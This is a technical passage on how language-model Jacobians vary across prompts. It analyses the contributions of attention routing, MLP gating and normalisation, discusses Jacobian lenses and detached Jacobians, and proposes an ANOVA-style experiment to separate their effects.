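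This is not a problem when S is the mean, because B is then zero by definition. For any other S with context-specific parts this strong, the bound on B would have to use the size of R_c instead of ‖S‖₂. The test is also only indirect, because the Mamba-2 matrices connect a position to itself, whereas the model averages over later positions.

### Individual and mean spectra in transformers

Golden (2025) provides evidence that matrices for single inputs have low rank. The method alters the gradient computation so that the resulting "detached" Jacobian for one input sequence reproduces the model's actual prediction almost exactly. In models from several families, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, these Jacobians concentrate in very few dimensions, and many of the leading singular vectors decode to concepts related to the most likely next token. However, a detached Jacobian differs from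 J_c because the altered gradient omits some of the ways a small change affects the output. Even if every J_c has low rank, the shared part may not, as the reordering example shows.

Ostrow and colleagues directly compared individual Jacobians with their mean. For each of four models, they used 768 exact one-token-ahead matrices from 96 prompts in 16 datasets. These matrices do not include the identity, so it does not raise their rank.

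For each matrix, they took the logarithms of the 100 largest singular values, normalised them, and used principal component analysis to plot each spectrum as a point. They fitted the analysis to the individual Jacobians, then plotted the mean Jacobian in the same space. In all four models, the mean had a spectrum unlike those of the matrices it averages.

A position on such a map does not show whether the mean's spectrum is flatter or steeper. The logarithm also gives small singular values more influence than they have on the squared norm, so two matrices with similar strongest directions could be placed apart because their small singular values differ. Comparing the stable rank of the mean with the average stable rank of the individual Jacobians would distinguish the reordering case from the sign case.

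They repeated the comparison for the subspaces spanned by the 100 leading input directions and by the 100 leading output directions. They measured the projector distance between each pair of subspaces and reduced the distances to two dimensions. The mean again differed from the individual matrices.

The mean's position on the map is harder to interpret. The models have widths between 2,304 and 5,120, and unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces at these widths would all be 13.8 to 14.0 apart, out of a maximum of 14.1. A two-dimensional map cannot accurately show hundreds of points that are all equally far from one another. The mean's subspace could therefore be closer to every individual subspace than those are to each other and still appear away from them on the map. Comparing the mean's average overlap with the individual matrices to the average overlap between pairs of individual matrices would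 show whether this is the case.

The design also limits how many dimensions of variation the sample can show. The 768 matrices can vary around their mean in at most 767 dimensions, the 96 prompt averages in at most 95, and the 16 dataset averages in at most 15. A finding that differences between domains are low-dimensional would therefore partly reflect the small number of datasets.

### One dominant direction in the early Mamba-2 lens

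The Mamba-2 lens of Wang and Reid is close to rank 1 in early layers. Its top singular component holds 86% of the squared norm at the start and 51% by layer 24, so the stable rank rises from about 1.2 to 2.0. If S is the fitted lens, the shared part is therefore almost one-dimensional in early layers. The top component aligns only weakly with the individual Jacobians from new prompts, and the full lens starts to agree with the mean of those Jacobians only in later layers.

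Comparing norms confirms that the individual Jacobians lack a component found in the lens. In early layers, the lens's norm is at least 0.51 times that of a typical Jacobian, so a component with 86% of the lens's squared norm would have at least 0.51² × 0.86 = 0.22 of a typical Jacobian's squared norm. If every Jacobian contained this component and their remainders were unrelated, the mean cosine between contexts would be at least 0.22, but the measured value at layer 0 is 0.033.

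Wang and Reid do not settle where the component comes from. It could come from effects on later positions, which the lens includes and the individual Jacobians do not. A small group of unusual contexts could also produce it. If 1% of contexts shared the same rank-1 Jacobian with 60 times the usual norm, and the rest had unrelated Jacobians, the mean would be almost exactly rank 1 and have 0.6 times the norm of an ordinary Jacobian. It would not resemble any of the ordinary Jacobians.

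Something similar may have happened in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*. Across 60 test prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first in that lens's readouts, and the weights responsible belonged to two of GPT-2's known massive-activation coordinates. Skipping more of the earliest positions during fitting improved the median rank in early layers (lower is better) from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32. This was still roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the activation. Wang and Reid follow the usual recipe of skipping 16 positions, but the further improvement at 32 suggests that this may not always be enough. Refitting the Mamba-2 lens with more positions skipped would be an easy test.

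The massive coordinate 2107 probably does not fully explain the Mamba-2 result. Its row holds at most 34% of the lens's norm where Wang and Reid measured it, which is less than the rank-1 component's share. Setting that row to zero had a limited effect on how well the lens recovered known intermediate concepts. For example, the score fell from 0.475 to 0.443 on multi-step questions and rose from 0.029 to 0.045 on poetry.

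A lens with a low stable rank can still have more than a few useful directions. Wang and Reid kept only the 16 strongest output directions of each of their two Mamba-2 lenses, one for the residual stream and one for the recurrent state, and scored the combined readout.

| Task | Full readout | 16 strongest directions of each lens |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.807 | 0.690 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.679 | 0.374 |
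| Typo correction | 0.714 | 0.132 |

Sixteen directions are nearly enough for arithmetic, but most of the useful information for typos lies in directions that contribute less to the squared norm. For the directions common to both lenses, keeping 64 instead of 16 reduced the typical loss from about two-thirds of the score to about one-third.

### The low-rank early lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues found low effective rank in a transformer too. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they counted how many dimensions account for a fixed share of the variance among the lens's token directions (the rows of W_U J̄) and divided that count by the width of the residual stream. The fraction is small in early layers, rises sharply a little over a third of the way through the network, where the directions span most of the residual stream, and rises again near the end as J̄ approaches the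 identity.

They also note that the token directions typically span the full residual stream. This is consistent with the early collapse because the two statements use different notions of rank. A matrix can have full exact rank and still have most of its variance in a few dimensions.

In the first third of the network, the lens's token directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the early collapse in rank. Over roughly the next 20% of the layers, the cosine between the two sets of directions rises to about 0.7. Readouts from the early layers are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails there or whether those layers contain no information that the model could readily put into words.

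Under the shared-mode model, longer spans would lower the rank in early layers, but the change should be gradual if the growth rates are fixed. The sharp rise suggests something else changes at that depth, such as the growth rates or the agreement between contexts. The measurement also includes the unembedding matrix, which weights output directions unequally, so it does not isolate the rank of J̄.

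The measurement also doesn't distinguish low rank in the individual Jacobians from low rank created by averaging. Repeating it on lenses fitted to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts would help. If the fraction of dimensions were small for one prompt and stayed small as prompts were added, the individual Jacobians would have low rank in much the same directions. If the fraction fell, that would suggest context-specific responses that cancel, as in the sign example. If it rose, that would suggest strong directions that differ between contexts.

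## How attention and the MLP each make the Jacobian depend on context

The weights are the same for every context, so Jacobians can differ only because of the network's nonlinear steps. A transformer block has three: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the activation function in the MLP, and the division by a vector's length in normalisation. Differentiating each step shows which parts of J_c change with the prompt.

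### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. Let x_i be the normalised residual-stream vector at position i. To compute its output at position r, a head scores every position i up to r, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

s_{ri} = x_rᵀ W_QK x_i

a_{ri} = exp(s_{ri}) / Σ_j exp(s_{rj})

Here x_r serves as the query and x_i as the key. The output is a weighted sum,

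o_r = Σ_i a_{ri} W_OV x_i.

The query-key matrix W_QK and the output-value matrix W_OV are the same in every prompt. If a nudge changes x_m by dx, the product rule gives

do_r = a_{rm} W_OV dx + Σ_i da_{ri} W_OV x_i.

The term a_{rm} W_OV dx is the value path, which carries the nudge from position m to position r at the existing attention weight. The sum over i is the pattern path, through which the nudge changes the attention weights, so the head mixes the positions in different proportions.

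The pattern path depends on the derivative of softmax:

da_{ri} = a_{ri} (ds_{ri} − Σ_j a_{rj} ds_{rj})

A weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. Substituting this into the pattern path gives

Σ_i a_{ri} (W_OV x_i − o_r)(ds_{ri} − Σ_j a_{rj} ds_{rj}),

which is a covariance with the attention weights as probabilities. It compares what each position contributes with how much its score changes. The pattern path is therefore zero if all scores change equally, or if all positions contribute the same vector.

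Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, split this covariance according to whether the nudge acts through the query or a key. Let μ_r = Σ_i a_{ri} x_i be the weighted mean of the vectors and C_r = Σ_i a_{ri} (x_i − μ_r)(x_i − μ_r)ᵀ their weighted covariance. The derivative of o_r with respect to x_m is the sum of three matrices:

| Part | Matrix |
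|---|---|
| Value path | a_{rm} W_OV |
| Pattern path, through the query | W_OV C_r W_QKᵀ, only if m = r |
| Pattern path, through the key | a_{rm} W_OV (x_m − μ_r)(W_QKᵀ x_r)ᵀ |

The query part appears only when m = r, because each position's query is computed only from that position's vector. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. W_QK then differs between pairs of positions, which complicates the query part but doesn't change the form of the value path.

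The pattern path can nearly vanish when a head puts almost all its weight on one token, while the value path remains. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on the structure of conscious experience, writes the softmax derivative as the matrix diag(a) − aaᵀ and notes that it approaches zero in this case. Do and Thai's upper bound on the query part is proportional to 1 − Σ_i a_{ri}². With two positions, this factor is 0.5 for equal weights and 0.02 for weights of 99% and 1%, which makes the bound about 25 times smaller.

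### Two tokens in two prompts

Suppose every vector is a single number, W_OV = 1 and W_QK = 0.5, and there is no normalisation or residual connection. The first token has x₁ = 2 in both prompts. The second token has x₂ = 1 in prompt A and x₂ = −1 in prompt B.

In prompt A, the head at position 2 gives the two tokens scores of 1 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. In prompt B, the scores are −1 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.18 and 0.82. The derivatives of the output at position 2 are:

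| Prompt | Nudged token | Value path | Query part | Key part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.62 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| A | Second | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| B | First | 0.18 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| B | Second | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.71 |

The pattern path can strengthen the value path's effect, leave it unchanged or reverse it. In prompt B, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the first token's weight from 0.182 to 0.175. The output falls from −0.453 to −0.457, but it would rise to −0.434 if the weights stayed the same.

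For the second token in prompt B, the value path alone shrinks a nudge to 0.82 times its size, while full attention enlarges it to 1.71 times its size. Do and Thai find directions with this reversal in all four models they tested, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. The pattern path is therefore not always a small correction.

### What freezing the pattern leaves in

A frozen-pattern Jacobian keeps the value path and drops the query-key path. Gurnee and colleagues compute one by setting the gradients through the query and key projections to zero, which they describe as separating "what gets moved" from "what gets attended to". Their default lens includes both paths.

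Frozen attention weights still differ across prompts. In the example, the frozen derivative for the first token is 0.62 in prompt A and 0.18 in prompt B. Its relative variance V is 0.23, all of it from attention routing, because the example has no MLP and W_OV is constant. Including the pattern path raises V to 0.56.

"Attention routing" can therefore refer to two effects on the Jacobian. The attention weights differ between prompts, and they also respond to small changes in the input within each prompt. Freezing the attention weights removes only the second effect. For example, a head might put all its weight on one token in prompt A and on another in prompt B. Its pattern path is zero in both prompts, so freezing changes nothing, but its Jacobians in the two prompts share no non-zero blocks.

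Removing both effects requires a head's attention weights to be the same for every input. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) does this during training by replacing the attention weights of selected heads with one fixed pattern. The derivative of such a head's output with respect to its normalised inputs is the same in every prompt.

The drop in V after freezing the attention pattern also doesn't measure the share of variation due to routing, because changes in the value and pattern paths can offset each other. Suppose the value path contributes 0.6 to the derivative in one prompt and 0.2 in another, while the pattern path contributes −0.2 and 0.2. The full derivative is 0.4 in both prompts, so V is 0, but freezing the pattern raises V to 0.2.

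Attention weights in real models depend strongly on the text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token in a document receives, averaged over the positions that read from it and weighted by the size of what each head writes. They compared these attention profiles across 67 language models and 850 documents, after removing the average trend with position. A model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus profile for the same document, but only 0.02 with their consensus profile for a different document.

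The value of 0.02 understates how similar the weights are overall, because removing the trend with position also removes patterns that all prompts share, such as a preference for the first token. Each head's share of the total is stable across documents. The heads' shares on one document had a correlation of 0.95 with the same model's average over its other documents. The text thus affects which tokens the heads attend to more than it affects how much each head contributes.

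Maiorca and colleagues also compared the attention profiles with Jacobians that include the pattern path and the MLPs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attention a token receives had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with the norm of its effect on the output. Attention weights are therefore a fair guide to which tokens have the largest derivatives, but the comparison measured only their norms, not their directions.

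### Slopes and gates in the MLP

The MLP processes each position separately, so its derivative has no paths between positions. A standard MLP computes W₂ φ(W₁x + b), where φ is the activation function, and its derivative is

W₂ diag(φ′(W₁x + b)) W₁.

The diagonal matrix holds the slopes of the hidden units, and only these slopes depend on the context. Each unit responds to one fixed input direction (its row of W₁) and writes along one fixed output direction (its column of W₂). Its slope determines how strongly a small change along the input direction changes the output.

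A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose unit k is on in a share p_k of contexts, and the matrices that the units contribute are perpendicular to one another and equal in norm. Then

1 − V = Σ_k p_k² / Σ_k p_k.

The sparsity of an MLP does not determine how much its Jacobian varies. If every unit is on in 10% of contexts, V is 0.9, but if a tenth of the units are always on and the others never are, V is 0. On average, the same number of units is active in both cases.

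Llama and many other current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two sets of hidden values, g = W_g x and u = W_u x:

W₂ [φ(g) ⊙ u]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the SwiGLU version, φ(g) is g times sigmoid(g), where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The product rule now gives two terms:

W₂ [diag(u ⊙ φ′(g)) W_g + diag(φ(g)) W_u]

A unit with g = 2 and u = 3 has the value φ(2) · 3 = 5.28. Its slope is 3.27 with respect to g and 1.76 with respect to u. In another context with g = 2 and u = −3, the slope for g is −3.27, while the slope for u is still 1.76. The mean slope for g over the two contexts is therefore zero. ReLU slopes cannot cancel like this because they are never negative.

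These formulas also limit how many dimensions one block's variation can span. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so for a given pair of positions, the value path is a sum of 32 fixed matrices, each scaled by an attention weight, and can vary in at most 32 dimensions. The MLP has 14,336 hidden units with two slopes each, which allows up to 28,672 dimensions.

The pattern path is less restricted because its directions depend on the vectors in the prompt. Each head has 128-dimensional keys and values, so its key part alone can span 128 × 128 = 16,384 dimensions. All these counts apply to derivatives with respect to normalised vectors.

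### Normalisation

RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama, divides a vector h of width d by its root-mean-square size η and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its derivative is

diag(γ) (1/η)(I − ĥĥᵀ), with η = ‖h‖/√d and ĥ = h/‖h‖.

The factor 1/η makes the response smaller when h is long. The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes any change along h, because making h longer does not alter the normalised vector. For example, if h = (3, 4) and both factors γ are 1, a change along h has no effect, and a perpendicular change is divided by 3.54. For h = (6, 8), a perpendicular change is divided by 7.07. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it also removes any change that raises all coordinates equally.

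At width 4,096, removing one direction hardly affects V. The removal matters more for a lens, which multiplies the Jacobian by the activation h, because the first normalisation after the source completely removes the direction of h. For a span that contains only an MLP with its normalisation and residual connection, J_c h is therefore exactly h, with no contribution from the MLP. A mean Jacobian averages over contexts in which the removed direction differs, so J̄h keeps some of the MLP's response. This may be one reason the exact matrix for a prompt does not always give a better readout than the mean.

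Some image networks use batch normalisation, which after training can divide by running averages instead of each input's own statistics. Shen and Li (2026) show in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* that the derivative of this step is then a fixed diagonal matrix, which adds no variation between inputs. Freezing RMSNorm at each prompt's own η also gives a diagonal matrix, but one that differs between prompts.

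### The detached Jacobian

Golden's detached Jacobian, introduced in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), freezes more than the attention pattern. For each input sequence, the method treats the attention weights, the gate values φ(g) and the normalisation sizes η as constants during backpropagation. Every remaining operation multiplies its input by a matrix, and the models have no added constants, so the whole network becomes linear for that sequence. This gives one matrix J⁺_i for each input token, and the model's output vector equals a sum over the tokens:

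y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

In this formula, x_i is the embedding of token i. The later paper *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit precision for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings does not come close to reproducing the output.

The gated unit with g = 2 and u = 3 shows why the two matrices differ. The detached version keeps only the slope for u, which is 1.76, and multiplying it by u gives the unit's exact value of 5.28. Multiplying both true slopes by their inputs gives 3.27 · 2 + 1.76 · 3 = 11.8, more than twice the unit's value. The true slopes are more accurate for small changes. If g and u both rise by 1%, the value rises by 0.119, compared with estimates of 0.118 from the true slopes and 0.053 from the detached slope.

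| | Full Jacobian | Frozen-pattern Jacobian | Detached Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights respond to a nudge | Yes | No | No |
| Gates and normalisation sizes respond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reproduces the output at its own input | No | No | Yes |
| Can differ between prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An exact match at one input is not evidence that the matrix stays the same across prompts. For any function f and any non-zero input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to f(x), regardless of how f behaves at other inputs. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the network's own weights, but they change with the frozen values. If g is −2 instead of 2, the detached slope for u is −0.24 instead of 1.76, and each slope reproduces the output exactly at its own input. Golden recomputes the matrices for every input sequence and notes that they are accurate only at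 that input, not near it.

### Two blocks in a row

Let A and M be the derivatives of attention and the MLP, each including the normalisation before it. The Jacobian of one block is then

(I + M)(I + A),

where the two identity matrices come from the residual connections. These matrices act on the vectors at all positions at once. For two blocks, the product is

(I + M₂)(I + A₂)(I + M₁)(I + A₁).

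Multiplying out the Jacobian of two blocks gives 16 terms. One is the identity, four contain a single layer, such as A₁ or M₂, and the other 11 combine layers. In the longest term, M₂A₂M₁A₁, each attention weight multiplies slopes from both MLPs, so the weight's effect depends on which hidden units are on.

A simple model shows how quickly the two sources of variation start to interact. Suppose a path passes through one attention weight and one MLP slope in each block, and each of these factors is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The effect along the path is the product of all the factors. The table splits the variance of this product into the part that remains when the MLP slopes are set to their averages, the part that remains when the attention weights are set to theirs, and an interaction between the two.

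| Blocks on the path | Attention alone | MLP alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 88% |

Real networks should be less entangled than this, because their residual connections add shorter paths with fewer factors. But over a long span there may still be no unique way to divide the variation between attention and the MLPs.

The factors are not independent in a real network either, because attention helps determine the MLP's input, and therefore its slopes. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of adding the rule "today is opposite day" to a prompt, which changes how the model must process everything that follows. If a head carries this rule to a later position, it can switch hidden units there on or off. A nudge reaching that position from another token is then scaled by different slopes, even if that token's attention weight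 has not changed. Freezing the attention pattern would not remove this difference, because the frozen weights still carry the rule forward. Some of the variation in MLP slopes can therefore come from attention routing.

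## Dividing the measured variation between attention and the MLP

The formulas for attention and the MLP show where context enters a Jacobian, but not how much of the variation comes from each. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the two contributions separately in a transformer. Ostrow and colleagues, for example, compare hundreds of Jacobians with their mean without separating the components. An experiment could separate them by combining the attention weights from one prompt with the MLP slopes from another.

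### Combining two prompts in one Jacobian

Running prompt i gives every attention weight, and running prompt j gives the slope of every hidden unit. A small perturbation then passes through the network with both sets held fixed, so every step multiplies it by a known matrix. The result is a Jacobian J_ij with the routing of prompt i and the gating of prompt j.

Many such pairs form a grid in which each row shares its attention weights and each column its slopes. Write J_i• for the average of row i, J_•j for the average of column j, and J_•• for the average of the whole grid. If i and j are independent, the variance splits exactly:

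E‖J_ij − J_••‖² = E‖J_i• − J_••‖² + E‖J_•j − J_••‖² + E‖J_ij − J_i• − J_•j + J_••‖²

From left to right, the terms after the equals sign are the attention effect, the gating effect and their interaction. This is an analysis of variance (ANOVA). *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the version for any number of inputs, in which each term's share of the total variance is its Sobol index.

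Suppose the Jacobian of one block is the single number (1 + g)(1 + a). Attention contributes a, which is 0.2 or 0.6, and the MLP contributes g, which is 0.1 or 0.9. All four combinations are equally common.

| | g = 0.1 | g = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2 | 1.32 | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| a = 0.6 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| Average | 1.54 | 2.66 | 2.10 |

The total variance is 0.41. The row averages lie 0.30 from the overall mean, so the attention effect is 0.30² = 0.09, or 22% of the total. The column averages lie 0.56 from the mean, so the gating effect is 0.56² ≈ 0.31, or 76%. The remaining 2% is interaction, because raising a from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.44 when g is 0.1 but 0.76 when g is 0.9.

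In a real experiment, each row average would come from a limited number of matrices, and its sampling error would inflate the estimated effects. Using inner products between different matrices avoids this, as it did for V.

| What the two matrices share | Average inner product in the example |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and slopes | 4.82 |
| Slopes only | 4.72 |
| Attention weights only | 4.50 |
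| Neither | 4.41 |

The attention effect is 4.50 − 4.41 = 0.09, and the gating effect is 4.72 − 4.41 = 0.31. Four prompts are enough to estimate every entry in the table once. Two supply attention weights and two supply slopes, and combining them gives four matrices. With 32 shared random projections, each set of four prompts takes 128 backward passes, so 200 sets would take 25,600.

This version leaves out the pattern path, through which a nudge changes the attention weights. Including it requires also storing the vectors in its query and key parts. Do and Thai combine those two parts into one contribution, separate from the value path, and an experiment could likewise treat the pattern path as a separate factor.

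*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) swaps attention weights between runs, though to study outputs and not Jacobians. It uses looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In one design, each prompt lists links between the nodes of a graph, and the model has to follow a link. The first run starts at C and answers D, because its prompt links C to D. The second run starts at A and answers B, but its prompt also links C to E. If the second run is given the first run's attention weights, it should look up C in its own prompt and answer E, because the swap changes where the model reads but not what is stored there.

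*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swaps attention weights between two training checkpoints of a model on identical prompts. As a control, it also gives a checkpoint its own attention weights back, which reproduces the original output scores to four decimal places. The equivalent check here is that J_pp, assembled from the stored values of a single prompt p, equals that prompt's ordinary frozen-pattern Jacobian.

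Golden's detached Jacobian does not separate the effects of attention and gating, because it freezes both at values from the same prompt.

### What complicates the split in real prompts

In a real prompt, attention weights and slopes are not independent. If a and g in the example are always high together or low together, the block's derivative is either 1.32 or 3.04, with a variance of 0.74. If one is always high when the other is low, the derivative is either 1.76 or 2.28, with a variance of only 0.07. The grid gives a variance of 0.41 in both cases, so its shares do not describe the variation in either population.

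*InstaSHAP* (2025) says that the variance splits completely when the inputs are independent, and names Sobol covariances as the best existing alternative when they are not. With this method, a component's share is the covariance between its effect and the full result. When we use the effects from the grid, attention accounts for 35% of the 0.74 and gating for 65%. In the population with a variance of 0.07, gating's share is 215% and attention's is −115%, because attention offsets most of the variation that gating would cause alone. A study should therefore report the variance across both real prompts and the grid.

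Some mixed settings might never occur in the model, because attention helps determine the slopes. For example, if a head passes on information about the word "not", combining its weights with slopes from a prompt without "not" gives a Jacobian that no actual run produces. Some of the interaction would then come from impossible combinations.

Another option is to swap the attention weights during the forward pass and let the MLPs compute new slopes from the resulting inputs. This counts slope changes caused by routing as part of the attention effect, whereas the grid of stored slopes counts them under gating. Comparing the two methods would show how much of the variation in gating originates in attention. The forward swap can still create unusual states, particularly if the prompts are unrelated. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, answers to questions without a biasing cue stayed correct after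 swaps in the middle layers, but those swaps were between two checkpoints reading the same prompt.

The prompts also need to have the same number of tokens, with each position playing the same role in every prompt. An attention pattern has one weight for every pair of positions, so a pattern from a 20-token prompt can't be used in a 30-token prompt. Cutting every prompt to 128 tokens makes the patterns the same size, but position 40 might hold a comma in one prompt and a name in another. A template such as "The capital of … is" gives each position the same role, provided the inserted names have equal numbers of tokens. However, it also makes the prompts much more alike than ordinary text, which could reduce the attention effect.

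*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models combine the tokens of a word, compared the outputs of layer 1 attention at the second token across pairs of words. The average cosine was 0.95 for words with the same first token and 0.74 for words with different first tokens. An experiment that used only words with the same first token would therefore leave little variation for attention to explain.

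Normalisation needs its own share of the variation. In the example, the MLP could have a constant slope of 0.5, which normalisation multiplies by 0.2 in one context and 1.8 in another. The two values of g would still be 0.1 and 0.9, but the 76% would be due to normalisation. Including normalisation as a third factor splits the variation into seven terms, four of which are interactions.

The split also depends on how many blocks the Jacobian spans. With 32 of these scalar blocks in a row, and every a and g independent, attention's share falls from 22% to 6%, while gating accounts for 49% and the interaction for 45%. These shares come from taking all the attention factors from one prompt and all the MLP factors from another. Single blocks are the best place to start because the separate effects are easier to interpret there.

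### Stopping gradients through queries and keys

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens without the pattern path by stopping gradients through queries and keys. This was one of five ways they computed the Jacobians for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they combined them across prompts using both the mean and the median. They scored each lens on how well its readouts recovered known intermediate concepts. They also removed a concept's lens direction from the residual stream and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

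The results were "fairly consistent" across these choices, and stopping the gradients sometimes increased the causal effect. The lens therefore does not seem to depend much on the pattern path. The effect may increase because responses along this path differ so much between prompts that they mostly add noise to the average, but Gurnee and colleagues do not test this.

Derivatives that give similar lenses can still vary by different amounts across contexts. Suppose the value path contributes 1 in every context, while the pattern path contributes +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half. The full derivative is then 2 or 0, and the frozen-pattern derivative is always 1. Both average 1, so they give the same lens, but V is 0.5 with the pattern path and 0 without it. Comparing V with and without the pattern path would still miss part of attention's effect, because the frozen attention weights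 differ between prompts.

### Estimates from single blocks

Fernando and Guitchounts come closer to isolating the MLP. They computed their 1,000 single-block Jacobians per layer on single-token inputs, so the Jacobians can differ only through normalisation and the MLP's slopes.

The plotted per-sample statistic is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median across samples is around 10⁶ in layers 0–4, between 10² and 10³ in layers 5–19, and between 10⁵ and 10⁶ in layers 20–31. The plot also shows the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the samples.

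The condition number describes how unevenly a matrix stretches its inputs, not whether two matrices agree. For example, diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) both have a condition number of 2 but stretch different directions. Even a wide range of condition numbers across samples would be hard to interpret, since it could come from changes in the smallest singular value, which hardly affects the Frobenius norm.

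The same experiment could still provide V without any new Jacobians. V requires only the average of the 1,000 matrices and the Frobenius norm of each one. Fernando and Guitchounts already compute both, but they do not report V. It would measure how much a transformer block's Jacobian can vary with no routing inside the block, and it could be compared with V for the same blocks in full prompts.

That comparison would still not give the exact share of the variation that comes from gating. With no other tokens present, the attention output contains only information from the last token, so the MLP receives a different input than it would in the full prompt, and its slopes could differ. The activation entering the block has also already passed through attention in earlier blocks, so differences in routing there can still affect the result.

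*Chaos in reason* measures MLP Jacobians on activations from ordinary runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For a gated MLP with hidden values g and u, it derives the approximation

‖J‖²/d ≈ F_down (F_gate · D + F_up · S).

Here d is the width of the residual stream, D is the mean squared slope with respect to g, and S is the mean squared slope with respect to u. The factors F depend only on the sizes of the weight matrices. The formula follows the measured average size of the Jacobian in every layer. It is least accurate in the second and third layers, where outlier tokens raise the average. Hidden-unit slopes, which need no backward pass, might therefore be enough to estimate how the size of the MLP Jacobian varies between contexts, but they would not show how its direction varies.

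For attention, *Chaos in reason* reports the largest singular value of the Jacobian for the whole sequence. It exceeds 1 in every layer and grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. This value is not directly comparable with the MLP's figure, which describes one token at a time. If all N positions put their full weight on the first token, a small change to that token changes the output equally at every position, and the total change is √N times as long as the change at one position. The value path can therefore produce this growth even when the pattern path is zero.

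A result from Maiorca and colleagues suggests an inexpensive estimate for attention in a single block. Write a_h for a head's attention weight between two positions and W_h for the fixed matrix that it scales in the value path. If the matrices W_h are perpendicular to one another, the variance of the value path is

Σ_h Var(a_h) ‖W_h‖².

Maiorca and colleagues found that in four trained models, the norm of the combined matrix was at most 17% below what it would be if the heads were perpendicular. So attention weights from ordinary forward passes could give a rough estimate of how much the value path varies. This estimate would leave out the pattern path and any effect of routing on the MLP's slopes.

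### Strong variation without softmax attention

Mamba-2's Jacobians vary strongly between contexts, although the model has no softmax attention. It does, however, have its own form of routing. Wang and Reid write the update of the recurrent state s and its output y as

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

where x_t is the input at position t. The effect of an input at position m on the output at a later position r passes through B_m, then A_{m+1} to A_r, and then C_r. These factors depend on the text, so their product works somewhat like an attention weight.

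Maiorca and colleagues provide evidence that the result is similar in practice. They ranked input tokens by the size of their derivatives in Mamba and in RWKV-4, another model without attention. These rankings matched the tokens that receive the most attention in transformers about as closely as rankings based on a transformer's own derivatives do. The Mamba-2 result therefore does not show how much variation would remain in a transformer without routing.

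Wang and Reid's Mamba-2 results show that Jacobians can vary greatly across prompts even when the nudge does not travel through other tokens. Their exact Jacobians measure how a nudge at one position changes the output at that same position, and information in Mamba-2 moves only forward, so an effect that leaves a position cannot return to it. Earlier tokens can still change the response through the stored state, because the nudge alters how the model updates and reads that state.

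Wang and Reid also fitted a lens to Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with the same width and nearly the same number of parameters. Exact same-position Jacobians for Pythia would allow a closer comparison, although the models would still differ in depth and training.

### Removing or replacing a component

Other studies switch off a component and measure how much the output changes. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppress attention updates from a chosen layer onwards in a GPT-style model. Predictions generally change less when the suppression starts at a later layer, though the pattern differs between tokens even within one prompt. They interpret this to mean that attention mainly gathers information from the context and that the MLP then refines each token's prediction.

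A component can have a large effect on the output without making the Jacobian vary. In the scalar block, if a is 0.6 in every context, removing attention lowers the derivative from 1.6(1 + g) to 1 + g, but attention accounts for none of the variance. So the smaller effect of late attention on predictions is not evidence that it contributes little to variation between Jacobians.

The relative importance of routing also depends heavily on the task. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), a model answers a question about ownership with a name. Replacing the layer 4 vector at that name with one from another prompt changed the model's later answer in 72 of 128 cases. Restoring the original attention weights at the answer position in layers 20–27 brought back the original answer in 71 of those 72. Restoring only the value vectors brought it back in 18.

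*Inside the LLM Word Factory* found the opposite for words that share their first token. Swapping the layer 1 attention output between two such words barely affected performance, lowering it from 0.94 to 0.92. Replacing the MLP's output closed 53% of the gap between words that the model combined successfully and words that it did not. The split of Jacobian variance between attention and the MLP might also depend on the task, so a single percentage for a whole model could hide large differences.

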